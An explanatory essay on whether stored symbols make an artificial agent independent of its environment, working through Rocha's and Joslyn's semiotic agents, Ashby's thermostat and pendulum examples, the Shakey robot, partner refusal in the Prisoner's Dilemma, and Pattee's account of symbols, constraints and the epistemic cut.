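# Whether stored symbols make an artificial agent independent of its environment

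## What does it mean for an agent to depend on its environment?

In artificial intelligence and the study of artificial life, an agent is a system that acts on its own in some environment, such as a robot in a building, a trading program in a market, or a simulated animal on a grid. Luis Rocha, then a complex-systems researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, observed in *From Artificial Life to Semiotic Agent Models* (1999) that people apply the word to anything from a subroutine to a conscious being. He proposed a stricter definition, in which an agent must be able to step out of the dynamics of its environment, and needs a stable memory that those dynamics do not change to do so. In *Towards Semiotic Agent-Based Models of Socio-Technical Organizations* (2000), Joslyn and Rocha used this idea in a design for simulated agents that store and exchange symbols.

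Other researchers hold that a system with no symbols can be an agent even if it is closely bound to its surroundings. Others locate agency in the way a living thing maintains itself, or in whether a system's behaviour is sensitive to its consequences. All these views rely on some notion of what it means for an agent to depend on its environment, which a room thermostat can illustrate.

### Agent, environment and state

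W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), defined an organism's environment in *Design for a Brain* (1952) as every variable whose changes affect the organism and every variable that the organism's behaviour changes. The definition also fits a thermostat that switches a heater on when the air in a room is colder than 20°C and off otherwise. The air temperature is part of the thermostat's environment because it affects the thermostat, and also because the thermostat changes it through the heater. The colour of the carpet is not, because it neither affects the thermostat nor is changed by it.

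The state of a system is the list of values that its variables have at one moment. For the room and thermostat together, two values will do: the air temperature, T, and the heater, h, which is 1 when on and 0 when off. Suppose that it is 5°C outside, that every ten minutes the room loses a tenth of the difference between inside and outside, and that the heater adds 2 degrees in the same time. Then:

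next T = T − 0.1 × (T − 5) + 2h, where h = 1 if T is below 20, and 0 otherwise.

At 18°C the heater is on and the room warms to 18.7°C, while at 21°C the heater is off and the room cools to 19.4°C. How the room reached 18°C and how long it has been there do not affect what happens next. Such a system is state-determined, meaning that its present state and present input fix its next state. The input here is the outdoor temperature, which affects the room but is not affected by it.

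Whether a system counts as state-determined depends on which variables one lists. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby described an experimenter who records only the angle of a pendulum, every quarter-second. Released at 30 degrees, the pendulum swings to 10 and then to −24. Released at 10 degrees, it swings to 3. An angle of 10 degrees can therefore be followed by either −24 or 3, so the angle alone is not a state-determined system. The system becomes state-determined when the experimenter also records the angular velocity.

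Two machines can be connected so that only one affects the other, or so that each affects the other. A heater on a clock timer warms the room, but the room has no effect on the timer. With a thermostat, the temperature works the switch and the switch changes the temperature. Ashby called this circular relation feedback. Its effects depend on how the parts are connected as well as on what they are. If one connection in a thermostat is reversed, the heater will run when the room is already too warm and make it warmer still. An agent and its environment are coupled, in the sense used in the debate over agency, when the state of each continuously determines how the other changes. Beer's *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on Agent-Environment Interaction* (1995) models the two this way and attributes the agent's behaviour to their interaction.

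Ashby also had an exact test for dependence. An observer holds every other variable fixed, changes variable *i*, and records the value of variable *j* at the next step. If that value is the same whatever the value of *i*, then *i* has no immediate effect on *j*. It may still affect *j* later through other variables, as the outdoor temperature affects the thermostat by changing the air temperature in the room. Ashby called *j* independent of *i* only if *i* had no effect on it, either immediately or through such a chain. By this test, the timer is independent of the room, but the thermostat is not. Dependence can also be absent in some states, since the heater stays off at both 22 and 25 degrees and a change in air temperature within that range has no immediate effect on it.

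This still leaves open where the agent ends and its environment begins. Ashby gave the example of a mechanic with an artificial arm, which can be treated as part of the man or as part of the machinery he is struggling with. Ashby accepted that the dividing line was partly arbitrary. Rocha took this arbitrariness as a reason to call agency in a coupled system "weak" and to reserve "strong" for agents that use a decoupled memory to explore alternatives.

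### From reflexes to a map

The thermostat with one threshold is a reactive controller. It has no internal state, so its output depends only on its present input. Blair's university lecture slides, *Reactive Agents* (2018), describe such agents as unable to remember, plan or reason logically. Rocha's own example was the wall-following robot. A simple one has a distance sensor on its right side, and steers right when the wall is too far away and left when it is too near. It can follow a long, crooked wall although nothing inside it corresponds to the wall's shape. The sensor, the motors and the wall together produce the path, and without a wall the robot turns in circles to the right.

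Nolfi (2002), in *Power and Limits of Reactive Agents*, showed that reactive robots, which have no internal state, can solve relatively complex tasks, partly by exploiting behaviour that emerges from the interaction between their movements and their surroundings. Rodney Brooks's robots, from the 1980s onward, belong to a related tradition.

With a single threshold, a thermostat would switch the heater on and off repeatedly whenever the air hovered near 20 degrees, so manufacturers commonly use two thresholds. The heater might switch on below 19 degrees and off above 21. At 20 degrees it may then be on or off, depending on which threshold the air last crossed. The controller therefore has an internal state, and nobody can predict its output from the present temperature alone. It is still coupled to the room, and it is still state-determined if the variables include the position of the switch.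 Nolfi placed many such cases between purely reactive agents and agents that work from representations. In some of them, the internal state encodes what the robot did earlier and so carries indirect information about where it has been.

Shakey, a robot developed at the Stanford Research Institute between 1966 and 1972, is the standard early case of a machine that stores a map. Controlled by a large computer over radio, it moved on wheels through half a dozen rooms furnished with big painted blocks, which it sensed with a television camera, a range-finder and touch-sensitive whiskers. According to *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), the 1971 version represented these rooms as statements in predicate calculus, a logical notation for properties and relations. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) reproduces a few of these statements. For example, at(robot, 6.2, 10) gives the robot's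 position in feet, and doorstatus(d1, open) records that a certain door is open. Given a goal, such as having the robot in another room, a planning program called STRIPS searched for a sequence of actions that would make the goal true according to the stored statements. The robot did not have to move or have the other room in view during this search.

The statement about the door stays the same until some routine rewrites it, so if a person shuts the door while Shakey is elsewhere, the statement still describes the door as open. Such a component is decoupled, meaning that its value does not change with the interaction between agent and environment until something reads or rewrites it. Rocha called agents with such a component "dynamically incoherent" with their environments, a term from the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee, and called coupled agents "dynamically coherent".

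Decoupling made Shakey's plans likely to fail. According to *Development of STRIPS for real-world robotics*, a set of lecture notes from Williams College, the first version of the robot, in 1969, carried out its plans without monitoring them, and almost every plan of any length failed because wheels slipped and measurements were off. The 1971 version had a program that monitored each plan as it ran and replanned when something went wrong. As Kuipers and colleagues recount, it also used the dark baseboards of the rooms to correct the accumulated error in its estimate of its position. It also had reflexes that kept it from moving while a whisker was touching something, unless a program overrode them.

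So the working Shakey was a coupled machine with a decoupled part, which is also what Joslyn and Rocha ask for. They describe their agents as negative-feedback controllers, which act to bring what they measure closer to their goals. A thermostat already does this, and the main thing Joslyn and Rocha add to the loop is stored memory.

### Symbols, representations and other kinds of memory

Shakey's statements consist of symbols. In this debate, a symbol is a discrete physical token whose effect depends on the code used to read it, not on the token's own physical activity. For example, a digital thermostat may store a night setting of 17 degrees as a pattern of electric charges. Those charges don't act on the heater directly. A circuit has to read the pattern as a number and compare it with the temperature from the sensor. Under a different code, the same charges would stand for a different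 number or a letter of the alphabet.

Older thermostats contain a strip of two metals that bends as it warms. In a broad sense, a representation is an internal structure that carries information about something and guides behaviour by it. The bend is a representation in this sense because it varies with the temperature and controls the heater. It is not a symbol, because the strip opens the switch by pushing on it.

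Definitions of representation vary considerably. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) describes representations as entities inside a cognitive system that stand for other things, often things outside it. The philosopher Gary Hatfield noted that many cognitive scientists equate representations with symbols, while others keep to the older idea of one thing standing for another. Equating representations with symbols fits naturally with what Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, calls the classical theory of cognition, which holds that a mind works by storing, comparing and rearranging symbol tokens. Anyone who equates the two will conclude that a robot without symbols has no representations, but that conclusion does not follow from the broader definition.

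A machine can also have a memory without having symbols. The thermostat with two thresholds stores which threshold the air last crossed in the position of a switch. The switch holds its position while the temperature stays between 19 and 21 degrees, which gives it some of the stability that Rocha wanted. But it acts by closing a circuit, without using a code.

Suppose an engineer trains a neural network on a year of heating records, and it learns to warm the house before people get up on weekdays. The network need not contain an entry for Monday at seven. The information is in the combined strengths of many connections, which is called distributed memory. Downes (2009), in *TNP 5. Distributed Representation*, makes a related point about a small network that stores facts about people. He writes that a unit represents a person through its connections with other units, not through any property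 of its own. Joslyn and Rocha use "memory" more narrowly, to mean a random-access store that an agent can consult at any time, whatever its own state or that of the environment.

Ashby raised a more radical doubt in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, arguing that memory is partly a relation between a system and whoever observes it. He considered a calculator that produces a 1 or a 2 depending on the magnetisation of a spot on a tape, which an operator set with a switch ten minutes earlier. An observer who can see the tape explains the output by the machine's present state, but one who cannot see it has to appeal to what happened ten minutes earlier, and will insist that the machine has a memory.

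The same reasoning applies to Shakey. If the list of variables includes the stored statements and the rest of the computer, the robot as a whole is as state-determined as the thermostat. This doesn't contradict the claim that its memory is decoupled, because that claim is about how one component changes.

### Four meanings of independence

Nearly everyone expects an agent to work without a person steering it. The first SRI report of 1966, which Nilsson reprints in part, stated the goal of building an automaton that could "function independently in realistic environments", and Joslyn and Rocha require action without direct external control. A thermostat meets that standard. The dispute is over at least four kinds of independence that are more demanding.

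An agent may act without present input, as a heater on a timer does, and this is easy to engineer. Walking, however, depends on information from the legs and the ground, even on a smooth pavement where it seems not to. Ashby's evidence was tabes dorsalis, a disease that severely upsets walking by stopping sensory signals from reaching the brain, although it leaves the outgoing commands intact.

Acting on information about something absent is a different capacity. Shakey's planner could use a door that the camera could not see, whereas the timer has no information about the room. This capacity requires some trace of the past to persist inside the agent, though the trace need not be a symbol. Ashby retold an observation by the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan, whose ducklings had a tin of water to wash in every morning. On the sixth morning the tin was dry, but they still went through the motions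 of washing for about ten minutes. The next day they soon gave up, and the day after that they waddled up to the tin and left. On the sixth morning they acted as if the water were there, and explaining this does not require a stored symbol.

Independence may also mean that the history of the environment does not determine what the agent does. If two agents with the same construction and starting state always act alike when given identical inputs, then that history determines their behaviour, however much they have stored. Two Shakey robots with the same program, initial map and sensor readings would produce the same plans. Their memory makes them depend less on present inputs and more on past ones. Randomness would stop history from fully determining behaviour, but adding a coin toss to a thermostat would hardly make it a better agent.

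Finally, an agent may choose among actions. Rocha began from a definition he credits to Thomas Aquinas, that an agent is an entity capable of election, or choice. He found "choice" too loaded with theology and philosophy, and preferred to speak of exploring different behaviour alternatives. Shakey's route-finding program did this mechanically, by comparing possible paths and returning the shortest. A fully deterministic program can do that, so an agent can choose in this sense even if past events determine everything it does. Whether a machine could do so without symbols is a further question.

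Much of the dispute depends on which of these senses a writer means, and Rocha's wording fits several. When he writes that an agent's next action depends on a stable memory as well as on its present state, he is describing the use of information about absent things. His remark that an agent's decision may go against the natural course of its environment suggests something closer to freedom from the environment's history, and his reference to exploring alternatives concerns choice. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. A robot can cross a dark room from memory without comparing any actions, and the fact that computers are deterministic is not evidence against a robot's ability to use a map.

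Whether symbols give a machine independence is a separate question from whether independence makes it an agent. Symbols might provide some of these four capacities and not others, and a memory without symbols might provide the same ones. On the second question, a person could accept that the map freed Shakey from its immediate surroundings and still maintain that the wall-follower was already an agent, or that neither machine ever was.

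## What is the argument that stored symbols free an agent from its surroundings?

Rocha's definition of strong agency is the conclusion of an argument about choice. He did not number the steps, but they run roughly as follows:

1. An agent must be able to choose what it does next.
2. Choosing requires alternatives to choose among.
3. A state-determined system has no alternatives, because its present state and input fix its next state.
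4. A stable, decoupled memory lets an agent explore alternatives.
5. Therefore only agents with such a memory are agents in the strong sense.

The conclusion that memory is necessary for having alternatives does not follow from premise 4, which is only that memory is sufficient. The argument also has to assume that every agent is either state-determined or equipped with a stable memory. Rocha does sort agents into these two classes, but a machine that acts on a coin toss fits neither, since its present state does not determine its next one and it need not remember anything.

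### Choice in Aquinas and in Rocha

The first two premises go back to Aquinas. In New Advent's *Question 13. Choice, which is an act of the will*, a translation from his *Summa Theologiae*, he defines choice as taking one thing in preference to another. Choice therefore requires several options and a prior comparison, and it cannot occur in anything that is "determinate to one". Rocha's argument is close to this, with the state-determined system as the thing that can go only one way.

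Aquinas set a stricter test than Rocha. He denied that a sheep chooses when it eats one grass and refuses another. He also denied that a hound chooses when it loses a stag at a crossroads, sniffs two of the roads and runs down the third without sniffing it, as if it had reasoned by elimination. In his view, nature has fixed an animal's appetite on one thing, and its behavior gets its order from its maker, as an arrow gets its course from the archer. He said the same of clocks. Shakey's planner would presumably fail this test too, because its program and stored statements fix which plan it returns.

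Rocha kept the requirement for alternatives and dropped the will, to which Aquinas thought choice belonged. That lets machines qualify, but it makes premise 3 hard to defend. Shakey could compare routes although its program fixed the result, so being determined cannot be what deprives a wall-following robot of alternatives. What the wall-follower lacks is any examination of possible actions. (Ashby's point that a machine's memory is part of its state, if the observer lists it, causes trouble for the same premise.)

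### Two classes of agent

Rocha's examples of coupled agents are the wall-following robot and state-determined automata, which are simple rule-following machines. He gives one very broad example of strong agency, "anything with symbolic memories and codes". Like Shakey, these agents stay coupled to their surroundings and also have memory.

The two kinds of agent also anticipate events differently. Adapting John Holland's account of adaptive agents, Rocha distinguishes implicit from explicit models. An implicit model is a rule that prescribes a current action suited to what usually happens next. The wall-follower steers left when it is too near the wall, which avoids a collision without the robot ever predicting one. Natural selection can build similar rules into an animal. An explicit model is a set of representations in stable memory that an agent uses to look ahead along several courses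 of action, as Shakey did. Rocha says that agents with explicit models have alternative behaviours, and he wanted such agents for studying decisions.

*Semiotic Agent Models for Simulating Socio-Technical Organizations* (Joslyn 1999), a companion to Rocha's paper, draws the same line between "dynamic" and "semiotic" agents (semiotics is the study of signs and symbols). It classes physical systems and purely instinctual agents as dynamic, and people, organisms and sufficiently complex software as semiotic. These lists overlap, since a purely instinctual animal is still an organism. Its cells also contain DNA, which Rocha treats as a symbolic memory with a code, so the animal would be a strong agent by Rocha's broad example even though all its models were implicit. Requiring an agent to use its symbols to compare actions would exclude the animal, but then having symbols would not be enough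 to make something a strong agent.

### The design of a semiotic agent

Joslyn and Rocha used the distinction to design simulated agents. They wanted to simulate organisations in which people work through computer networks, beginning with a 911 emergency service. They thought state-determined automata were too simple to represent the people. Their design has six requirements, which a simulated ambulance dispatcher can illustrate.

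The first is measurement, through which the dispatcher perceives only certain aspects of the simulated city, such as incoming calls and the reported positions of ambulances.

It also needs separate components for evaluation and action, so that it can rate a long queue of calls as bad before it has learned how to shorten one. This design is modeled on a simulation by Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, which combined learning with natural selection in a population of artificial creatures. As Rocha describes it, each creature had two neural networks. One rated the creature's situation and stayed fixed for life. The other chose the creature's movements, and a learning rule adjusted it whenever the first network's rating rose or fell.

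The third requirement is the stable, decoupled memory. For the dispatcher this would be a log of past calls and their outcomes.

Its behaviour must also be asynchronous. In many simulations every agent moves at each tick of a common clock, but the dispatcher acts when a call comes in or when its scheduled turn arrives.

Communication has to be situated, meaning that messages are tokens in the simulated world and are subject to its laws, rather than reaching everyone at once through a perfect channel. Joslyn and Rocha cite a 1991 simulation by Edwin Hutchins and Brian Hazlehurst in which agents had to learn how the phases of the moon relate to the tides. The agents did far better when they could learn from artifacts left by earlier generations than by direct learning alone.

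Finally, the agents share some knowledge, as dispatchers might share a street map. The evidence for this requirement came from work on voting by Diana Richards and colleagues (1998). When many voters choose among many options, majority voting can fail to produce a clear winner because each option loses to some other. The researchers found that this happens much less often if the voters agree about which options resemble one another.

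In Joslyn's *Virtual Environments as Constraints on Decision Making in Agent Models*, these parts form a loop. Measurements become "beliefs" about present and past states, a decision component uses them together with "desires", or goal states, to pick an action, and the action changes what the agent measures next. Joslyn attributes the agent's autonomy of action to the decoupled memory together with a decision function that has its own separate representation, so even in the design, autonomy does not come from memory alone. Joslyn and Rocha reported no runs of a semiotic agent because they were still drafting designs and comparing simulation software. The case for the design therefore rests on the argument and on other people's simulations.

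### Why acting out of step is not enough

Joslyn and Rocha argue that an agent can be asynchronous, acting out of step with everything else, without being decoupled from its environment. A thermostat that checked the temperature only when somebody opened a door would act at irregular moments, but its state and the temperature would still determine what it did. Joslyn and Rocha's own example is Ackley and Littman's creatures, which reproduced when they had enough energy, each at its own time. Both of the creatures' networks were state-determined, so the creatures remained coupled to their environment. Rocha had wavered on this, writing in his 1999 paper that the same creatures' asynchrony gave the model a degree of dynamical incoherence, his term for decoupling.

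Joslyn and Rocha name four things that do decouple:

- shared knowledge structures that persist in the environment for long periods;
- the memory banks in which agents store what they know;
- tokens used in communication, which stay in the environment until an agent picks them up;
- selection, which removes some agents and multiplies others, and so intervenes in the system from outside, like a switch.

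Only the memory banks are inside the agent, which fits badly with premise 4, because that premise concerns an agent's own memory. If a persistent token in the environment is enough, then a robot with no memory that turned left at every painted arrow would have an element of decoupling, although it would still be a reactive controller. Selection fits the premise even less well, because it may change which agents exist but gives none of them a choice. Rocha's 1999 list included the other three elements but not selection.

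### Syntactic autonomy

Rocha (2000), in *Syntactic Autonomy*, went further and argued that a system without symbols has no interesting autonomy. His argument starts from self-organising systems, which settle without direction into one of a few stable patterns, called attractors. A neural network may classify what is in front of it by settling into one pattern when shown a cat and another when shown a dog. But the classification is right or wrong only because of its consequences in the world, and when it is wrong, a trainer or natural selection has to change the network. Rocha concludes that the meaning of the patterns belongs to the network and its whole environment together. He argues that the behaviour does too, because it results as much from the laws of the environment as from the agent's own rules, and that any boundary between the two is arbitrary. Other researchers dispute that last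 step.

In Rocha's view, a code changes this. The genetic code maps codons, which are triplets of DNA letters, to amino acids, and every cell contains the machinery that reads it. Conditions outside the cell affect which genes the machinery reads, but they don't alter the code. Rocha calls having an internally specified code syntactic autonomy, and considers it the only non-arbitrary way to separate a system from its surroundings. A shared code also connects the systems that have it. Bacteria can make human proteins from human genes because they read DNA by the same rules, while a rock or a river cannot read it.

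In *Syntactic Autonomy*, Rocha (1998) accepted that a self-organising system is autonomous in its organisation if it produces and renews all the processes that sustain it. He claimed only that the system's meanings depend on the environment. By 2000, he was calling organisational autonomy an abstraction that relies on an arbitrary boundary.

The genetic code separates organisms from rocks, but it is a poor guide to where one agent ends and another begins, because nearly all organisms share it. Two bacteria side by side have the same code, just as two Shakeys would have the same programming language, so an observer has to tell them apart by their membranes or metal casings. Rocha considers these spatial boundaries arbitrary in coupled systems. The code is "private" only in the sense that organisms contain the means of reading it. The argument for strong agency also began with choice, and having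 a code does not amount to choosing anything.

Rocha also used cellular automata to study how a code could arise in a system that had none. Each automaton was a row of cells that were either on or off, and each cell updated according to its own state and the states of three neighbours on either side. The task is for the whole row to turn on if most cells started on, and off otherwise, though no cell has access to the state of the whole row. James Crutchfield and Melanie Mitchell had evolved rules for this task with a genetic algorithm, a program that keeps the better candidates and mutates them. Most of the resulting rules simply expanded large blocks of like cells. In a few cleverer rules, the borders between patterns travelled along the row and produced new borders when they collided, acting like signals that carried information from distant parts of the row.

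Rocha accepted that these signals were not full symbols, because they might be specific to one task. He therefore evolved rules that had to do a second task too. In one version, the row had to turn on only if both its left and right halves had started mostly on. His best all-round rule for this pair of tasks scored 78 per cent on the original task and 77 per cent on the new one, in rows of 149 cells. He took such results as a sign that the signals were becoming more arbitrary, and so more like symbols. The evidence is thin, because a rule that always turned everything off would score about 75 per cent on the new task. By Rocha's own estimate, both halves start mostly on in only a quarter of random rows. A more specialised rule scored 84 per cent on the new task but only 64 per cent on the original one.

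### Memory, codes and alternatives

The automaton has something like a code, but no stable memory, and it is state-determined throughout. Rocha treats stable memory, an arbitrary code and represented alternatives as if they occur together. They do in Shakey, but other systems have only one or two of them.

The thermostat with two thresholds has a fairly stable memory, but no code and no alternatives to consider. The digital thermostat with its stored night setting has both a stable memory and a code, so it fits Rocha's description "anything with symbolic memories and codes". But it does only one thing at each temperature and never considers another. If premise 4 were true as stated, the digital thermostat would still be a strong agent.

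Joslyn describes a code without memory. He imagines a simple organism in the sea, with warm water above it and cold water below. It can sense that it is too hot, too cold or just right, and can go up, go down or do nothing, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to assign actions to sensations. Joslyn counts three that keep the organism alive, and all three send it down when it is too hot and up when it is too cold. Since no law of nature requires one assignment over another, he treats the assignment as a code and calls the organism a semiotic control system. It is also a reactive controller, with exactly one response to each sensation.

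Rocha himself allows that a system may have alternatives without symbols. In *Syntactic Autonomy* he writes that the attractors of a self-organising system offer the alternatives that selection needs, and that one can think of them as a distributed memory. He does not regard this as strong agency because something outside the system does the selecting. That distinction is reasonable, but it replaces premise 3, that a system without symbols has no alternatives, with the weaker claim that such a system does not select among them by itself. In a note to the same paper he also accepts that every physical memory changes at some rate, and counts one as stable only relative to the time scale on which the agent and its environment interact. By that standard, an agent can be more or less decoupled from its environment.

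Joslyn weakened the argument in another way. He held that a semiotic agent need not predict the consequences of its actions. He also conceded that an observer may be unable to tell a deliberating agent from one that behaves randomly, or from a deterministic one that is too complicated to work out. He required that people have to model the system as a decision-maker, and he was willing to count quite simple systems as agents on those terms. In his paper on virtual environments, Joslyn defined semiotic agents as having enough freedom that nobody can predict their specific actions at the chosen scale of observation. Whether a system meets this standard depends partly on how much the observer knows. Rocha had objected to weak agency because it depended on an observer's judgement, and the same objection applies to strong agency as Joslyn describes it.

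### Players who can refuse to play

Rocha's treatment of the Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates the same difficulty. Two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. In one common version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Kristian Lindgren simulated populations of players who met repeatedly and whose strategies evolved. He wrote each strategy as a string of digits. For example, 01 means "defect if the opponent defected last time, cooperate if the opponent cooperated". Longer strings encoded strategies that depended on more past moves.

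Rocha classes Lindgren's players as dynamically coherent, or coupled, because they all update at once, they cannot choose when or whether to take part, and a short list of past moves determines what they do. Yet each player's string is a discrete token that works only through a code and does not change during play. If symbols in stable memory were enough to make an agent independent of its surroundings, these players would qualify, but Rocha excludes them because they lack options.

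He then says that players become less coherent when they can refuse a partner, as in Stanley, Ashlock and Tesfatsion, in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Choice and Refusal of Partners*. Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues, in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, explain how a slightly simpler version works. Each player keeps an expected payoff for every other player and updates it after each encounter:

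new expectation = ω × old expectation + (1 − ω) × latest payoff

Here ω is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight a player gives to the past. A player refuses anyone whose expected payoff is below a fixed minimum, and offers a game to whoever has the highest expected payoff. Suppose ω is 0.7, the minimum is 1.6, and a player initially expects 3 points from a newcomer. If the newcomer defects and leaves the player with nothing, the expectation falls to 2.1, still above the minimum. After a second such defection it falls to 1.47, and the player refuses the newcomer's next offer.

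Refusal adds an action and a threshold that triggers it, much as a thermostat has a threshold for its heater. The player's moves within each game still come from a fixed, deterministic machine with a limited number of states. Rocha calls these players less coherent because they can "decouple themselves" from the continuing play of strategies. But the word earlier described a memory whose value does not change with the interaction, and here it means leaving the game, which a player could do without remembering anything, by refusing everyone.

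The higher cooperation that Rocha mentions gives his case little support. Stanley and colleagues found that mutual cooperation emerged faster when players could choose and refuse partners. But Ashlock and colleagues found that when players tolerated few defections, or when refusal and isolation carried little penalty, some populations ended with every player alone, neither making nor accepting offers. Those players had left the game completely, so it would be odd to rank them as the strongest agents in the simulation.

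The other half of the mechanism suits Rocha's purpose better. A player ranks possible partners by expected payoff and makes an offer to the best. In doing so it compares alternatives using stored information, and the process is deterministic except for random draws to settle ties. A defender of the argument could rewrite premise 4 to require that an agent store representations of its possible actions and compare them before acting. This is close to Rocha's notion of an explicit model, and it sorts most of the cases sensibly. Shakey qualifies, and perhaps the player who ranks partners does too, while the digital thermostat, the sea creature and Lindgren's players do not. But the rewritten premise no longer mentions symbols, so anyone who wants to keep them in the definition of agency has to show that an agent cannot store and compare possible actions in some other form.

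## What physical property would let a symbol stand apart from the dynamics around it?

Rocha took the idea of a decoupled memory from Howard Pattee, a physicist at Binghamton University who worked on the origin of life. *The Physics of Symbols* (Pattee, 2001) begins with the statistician Karl Pearson's 1892 question of what physically distinguishes living things from lifeless ones if both consist of particles that obey the same laws of motion. Pattee answers that living things have a memory that controls their own construction. He then had to explain how matter that obeys deterministic laws could hold and use a memory. His explanation is the physical basis for Rocha's claim that a symbol can stand apart from its surroundings.

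### Laws without alternatives

A law of motion specifies how fast each variable changes. For a frictionless pendulum of length L, at angle θ and with angular velocity v, where g is the strength of gravity, there are two equations:

rate of change of θ = v

rate of change of v = −(g/L) × sin θ

Anyone who knows a pendulum's angle and velocity at one moment can calculate them for every earlier and later moment, because only one path runs through each state. Pattee argued in 1969 that such a description allows no alternatives, and therefore apparently no heredity.

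The same law describes every pendulum, but its equations do not contain the starting angle, which somebody has to measure or set for a particular pendulum on a particular occasion. Pattee looked for alternatives in what the law does not specify. On his account, a system has a memory if it could follow several paths and contains a mechanism whose state determines which one it follows.

A Jacquard loom weaves patterns from punched cards. For each row of cloth, a hole in the card lets a hook lift its thread, and solid card keeps the thread down. Changing the set of cards changes the pattern, for example from roses to stripes.

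The alternatives are the cloths that other cards would have produced. With its cards in place, the loom is as state-determined as the pendulum. Pattee presented his account as an answer to Lucretius, the Roman poet who asked how living things could escape an unbroken chain of causes, but he added that it was still a long way from free will. His account does give a better reading of Rocha's premise that a state-determined system has no alternatives. A system without a memory may have many possible outcomes, but it has no separate part whose state determines which one occurs. The loom's cards are such a part, and the weaver chooses them. In organisms, mutation and natural selection do the equivalent.

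### States with equal energy

A memory has to be able to remain in any of its states. A ball in a bowl rolls to the bottom wherever it started, so its position soon carries no information about where that was. In an egg tray with hollows of equal depth, the ball stays in whichever hollow it landed in. Pattee calls this property energy degeneracy, meaning that several states have the same energy, so the laws of motion do not favour one over another. If one hollow were much deeper than the rest, shaking the tray would tend to move the ball there, whatever its position had recorded.

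The hollows need walls as well as equal energy, so that leaving a hollow takes more energy than ordinary disturbances supply. A ball on a level table has the same energy everywhere, but without walls a draught can move it.

The loom's cards have both features. Any pattern of holes lasts about as well as any other, and a card keeps its pattern in a drawer. The loom's drive supplies all the energy that lifts the threads, and the cards supply none. In *Symbols and dynamics in the brain*, an essay on Pattee's work, Cariani (2001) treats this as the mark of information in biology: a difference in arrangement, rather than in energy, switches the system from one state to another.

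Such a memory is rate-independent, meaning its effect does not depend on when or how fast the system reads it. The loom takes twice as long at half speed but weaves the same cloth, and cards from a century ago still work. Physical laws, by contrast, describe rates of change and have no memory. Pattee called this the most obvious reason biology needs different models from physics.

### A constraint that leaves the alternatives open

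Something has to connect the resting memory to the moving system. Pattee proposes that a special kind of constraint does this. A constraint is a structure that limits how other things can move, and a railway track is an ordinary example. Locating a train on a map would normally take two coordinates, but the track permanently confines the train to one line, so the distance along that line is enough.

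A floor constrains a rolling wheel differently. If the wheel stays upright, its configuration takes three numbers: its position, x and y, and the direction θ in which it points. It cannot slide sideways, so any small movements dx and dy have to satisfy

sin θ × dx − cos θ × dy = 0.

At any moment the wheel therefore has only two independent motions, rolling and turning. But this equation cannot be converted into one that links x, y and θ themselves, because the wheel can reach every position pointing in every direction by combining rolls and turns, as a driver does when parallel parking. Physicists call such a constraint non-holonomic, though Pattee prefers non-integrable. It limits how the system can move at a given moment without limiting where it can end up. Describing the wheel's configuration therefore takes three numbers, even though it has only two ways of moving.

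Pattee counts switches, latches, clock escapements and enzymes among these constraints. Unlike the wheel, they can take a shape that depends partly on a memory and partly on the process they control. A hook in the loom, for example, is free to rise or stay down until it meets the card. The card determines which it does, the drive supplies the lift, and the hook is then free again for the next row. A hook welded in the raised position would be fixed, like the railway track. The wheel satisfies the mathematics without remembering or controlling anything, so non-integrability cannot be sufficient for control. Pattee claims only that it is necessary.

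### The epistemic cut

A sufficiently complete description of a machine can leave out the fact that one part controls another. Pattee took this argument from the mathematician John von Neumann, who made it about measurement. Physical laws can be used to predict what a system S will do only after a measuring device M supplies its initial state. M is also a physical object, so a physicist may add it to the description and apply the same laws to S + M. But the larger system has an initial state too, and measuring that takes a further device, M′. Adding M′ creates a need for yet another device, and so on without end.

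Information Philosopher's *Locating the Heisenberg/von Neumann "Cut" (the Schnitt)* quotes von Neumann's example of a thermometer. One can calculate as far as the mercury, the scale, the retina or the brain, but at some point one has to stop and say that the observer perceives the result.

Pattee calls the stopping place the epistemic cut. It separates whatever does the measuring from what it measures. Measurement turns a physical state into a symbol, and he regards control as the inverse, turning a symbol into a physical state, so the argument covers both. A complete mechanical description of the loom and its cards would predict the position of every thread. It would include levers and pieces of card but no instructions, because the same equations would describe both the controller and what it controls.

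An opponent could reply that control is only a way of talking. Pattee partly agrees. In *The Physics of Symbols Evolved Before Consciousness* (2015), he repeats that the cut does not divide the world into two kinds of substance, and that one ends the regress only by choosing, "seemingly arbitrarily", where to put it. He defends the cut by arguing that physics needs one too, since no law specifies what to measure or when, and nobody can test a law without measuring initial conditions. This is a good reason to think that anyone who describes the world needs the distinction, but a weaker reason to think that it marks a physical difference between things.

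The regress is a problem for Rocha, who wanted a boundary between agent and environment that did not depend on an observer. It gives no reason to draw the boundary around a robot rather than around the robot's camera. Pattee did think, however, that the first such division arose with life, between an organism's genes and the body they help to build.

### From inert sequence to active protein

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, abbreviated A, C, G and T. Almost any order is possible, and the different orders have nearly the same energy. To use a gene, a cell first copies it into a related molecule, messenger RNA. A molecular machine called the ribosome then moves along the RNA one codon, or three letters, at a time. For each codon, a molecule called a transfer RNA brings the matching amino acid, and the ribosome adds it to a growing chain. The DNA codon TCA, for example, adds serine.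 The chain folds into a protein, whose shape lets it speed up some chemical reactions and not others.

Pattee stresses that copying and translation treat all sequences alike, whether or not the gene is useful. Differences between sequences become differences in what the molecules do only when the amino acid chain folds. The gene does not specify how to fold, since that follows from the physics of the chain. *Material Representations* (Rocha and Hordijk, 2005) therefore describes genes as stored initial conditions rather than complete programs. The environment can also affect later steps. In some crocodiles, for instance, nest temperature determines the sex of the young.

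Rocha and Hordijk explain decoupling by comparing a gene with its protein. A patient who lacks a protein may be able to take it as medication, but it joins the body's chemistry directly and the patient has to keep taking it. An organism with the gene can make the protein whenever it needs it. The gene's sequence has almost no effect on the chemistry around it until the cell reads the gene.

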